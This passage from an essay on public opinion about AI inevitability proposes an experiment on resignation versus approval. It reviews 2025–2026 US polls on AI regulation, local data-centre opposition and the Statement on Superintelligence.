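None of these experiments isolates the effect of being told that AI is inevitable. A better experiment would give everyone the same short article about AGI, except for one sentence. One group would read that companies will certainly build AGI whatever governments do. A second would read that they will very probably build it, and a third that they will build it unless governments agree to stop them. A control group would read the article without that sentence. Researchers could then repeat all four versions with an added sentence about a race with China.

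Every version would need to give the same date for AGI and describe the same abilities. Otherwise, people who read that AGI is certain might also conclude that it is nearer or more powerful, and want more regulation for that reason. The researchers would also need to check whether readers believed the claim about how likely AGI is. If Laurin and colleagues are right, the "certainly" version should make people more accepting and the "very probably" version less so, but only if they expect AGI to affect them.

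Survey questions should distinguish approval of AGI from resignation to it. Researchers could ask how desirable AGI would be, whether the government should restrict it, and whether restrictions would work. They could then invite every respondent to write to a legislator. People resigned to AGI would still call it undesirable but would be less likely to write.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If answers varied as much as they seem to have in the study by Brodeur and colleagues (a standard deviation of about 48 points), researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or about 5,700 across four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change.

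### Expecting AI without wanting it

Polls can show whether people who expect AI also approve of it, but not what caused their opinions. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, yet only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. At least 45 per cent or so of the sample therefore expected development they did not support.

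The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. In the same sample, 49 per cent expected such AI within five years, so a belief that it was far away does not explain this view.

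The institute had an interest in the result, because it campaigns for the restrictions that its poll found to be popular. The question also made caution easy to choose, because few people will say a company should build something dangerous before proving it safe. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that answers to questions about AI depend heavily on wording. It also notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

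Researchers with no such campaign have found a similar demand for regulation. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans, and 65 per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country agreed. Wanting more regulation is a much milder position than wanting a prohibition, but even some enthusiasts do not think the government should simply let AI develop.

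People can also use AI without approving of it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinions of it were getting worse. An office worker may use a chatbot because her employer expects it, or because she would work more slowly than her colleagues without it. She may also find it useful and still want the government to control the company that makes it. Adoption figures therefore can't show that the public has accepted AI, let alone AGI.

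It is harder to tell how many people have resigned themselves to AI. Expecting companies to build it without safeguards is different from thinking that nobody could make them add any. A pollster could separate the two views by asking, "If most countries wanted to stop companies from building superhuman AI, could they?" People who answered no but still wanted the companies stopped would be resigned.

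### Data centres next door

Talk of inevitability is probably not making Americans give up, since they are fighting hard against data centres. In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, 49 per cent opposed building new ones in their area and 21 per cent were in favour. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61 per cent and support had fallen to 14 per cent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Protesters were rallying against data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

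Opinions of AI in general hardly changed over the same four months. In the first survey, 42 per cent of people expected it to harm the country, compared with 39 per cent in the second, a difference within the margin of error. People who used AI often were much less pessimistic about its effects on the country than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres almost as much.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose new data centres in their area |
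|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| A few times | 40% | 60% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 60% |

This fits what Laurin and colleagues found about restrictions that are likely but not certain. A data centre affects the people who live near it, and a council or a state can still refuse permission. AGI seems more remote, and few people know whom to ask to stop it. People have more reason to oppose something when they have a realistic chance of preventing it, so telling them that AI is inevitable may have little effect on whether they oppose a local data centre.

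But people also object to data centres for practical reasons. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Asked for reasons, 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use. Someone worried about her electricity bill might object just as strongly to an aluminium smelter, so opposing a data centre does not necessarily mean opposing AGI.

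Quinnipiac's figure was also 16 points higher than Annenberg's from about the same time. Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center", while Annenberg asked about data centres in general and recorded 30 per cent as neutral. The wording may explain much of the gap. Annenberg's 12-point rise is more reliable, because Annenberg asked the same question both times.

The public does not seem to have accepted the race with China as a reason to welcome AI, either. In the summer survey, people who expected AI to have a negative effect on American competition with China outnumbered those who expected a positive one by 38 percentage points. Some of the pessimists may have meant that China would win, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous. The result shows that the race narrative has not made people optimistic, but not that it has failed, because someone who fears that China will win might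 still support faster development.

### Refusing in public

On 22 October 2025, three days after publishing its poll, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but the new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people have signed it.

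The signatories were self-selected and gave up nothing by signing, so they are weaker evidence of public opinion than a representative poll. But they do show that people can expect superintelligence without accepting it, since many of the scientists who signed did so because they thought companies might build it soon. State legislators have likewise kept passing AI laws despite warnings that the laws would help China.

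Years of hearing that AI is inevitable have not made most Americans approve of building it without restraint. Polls can't rule out that they would have been even more hostile if they hadn't heard this. Polls also can't show how many people would have joined a protest or signed the statement but decided there was no point.
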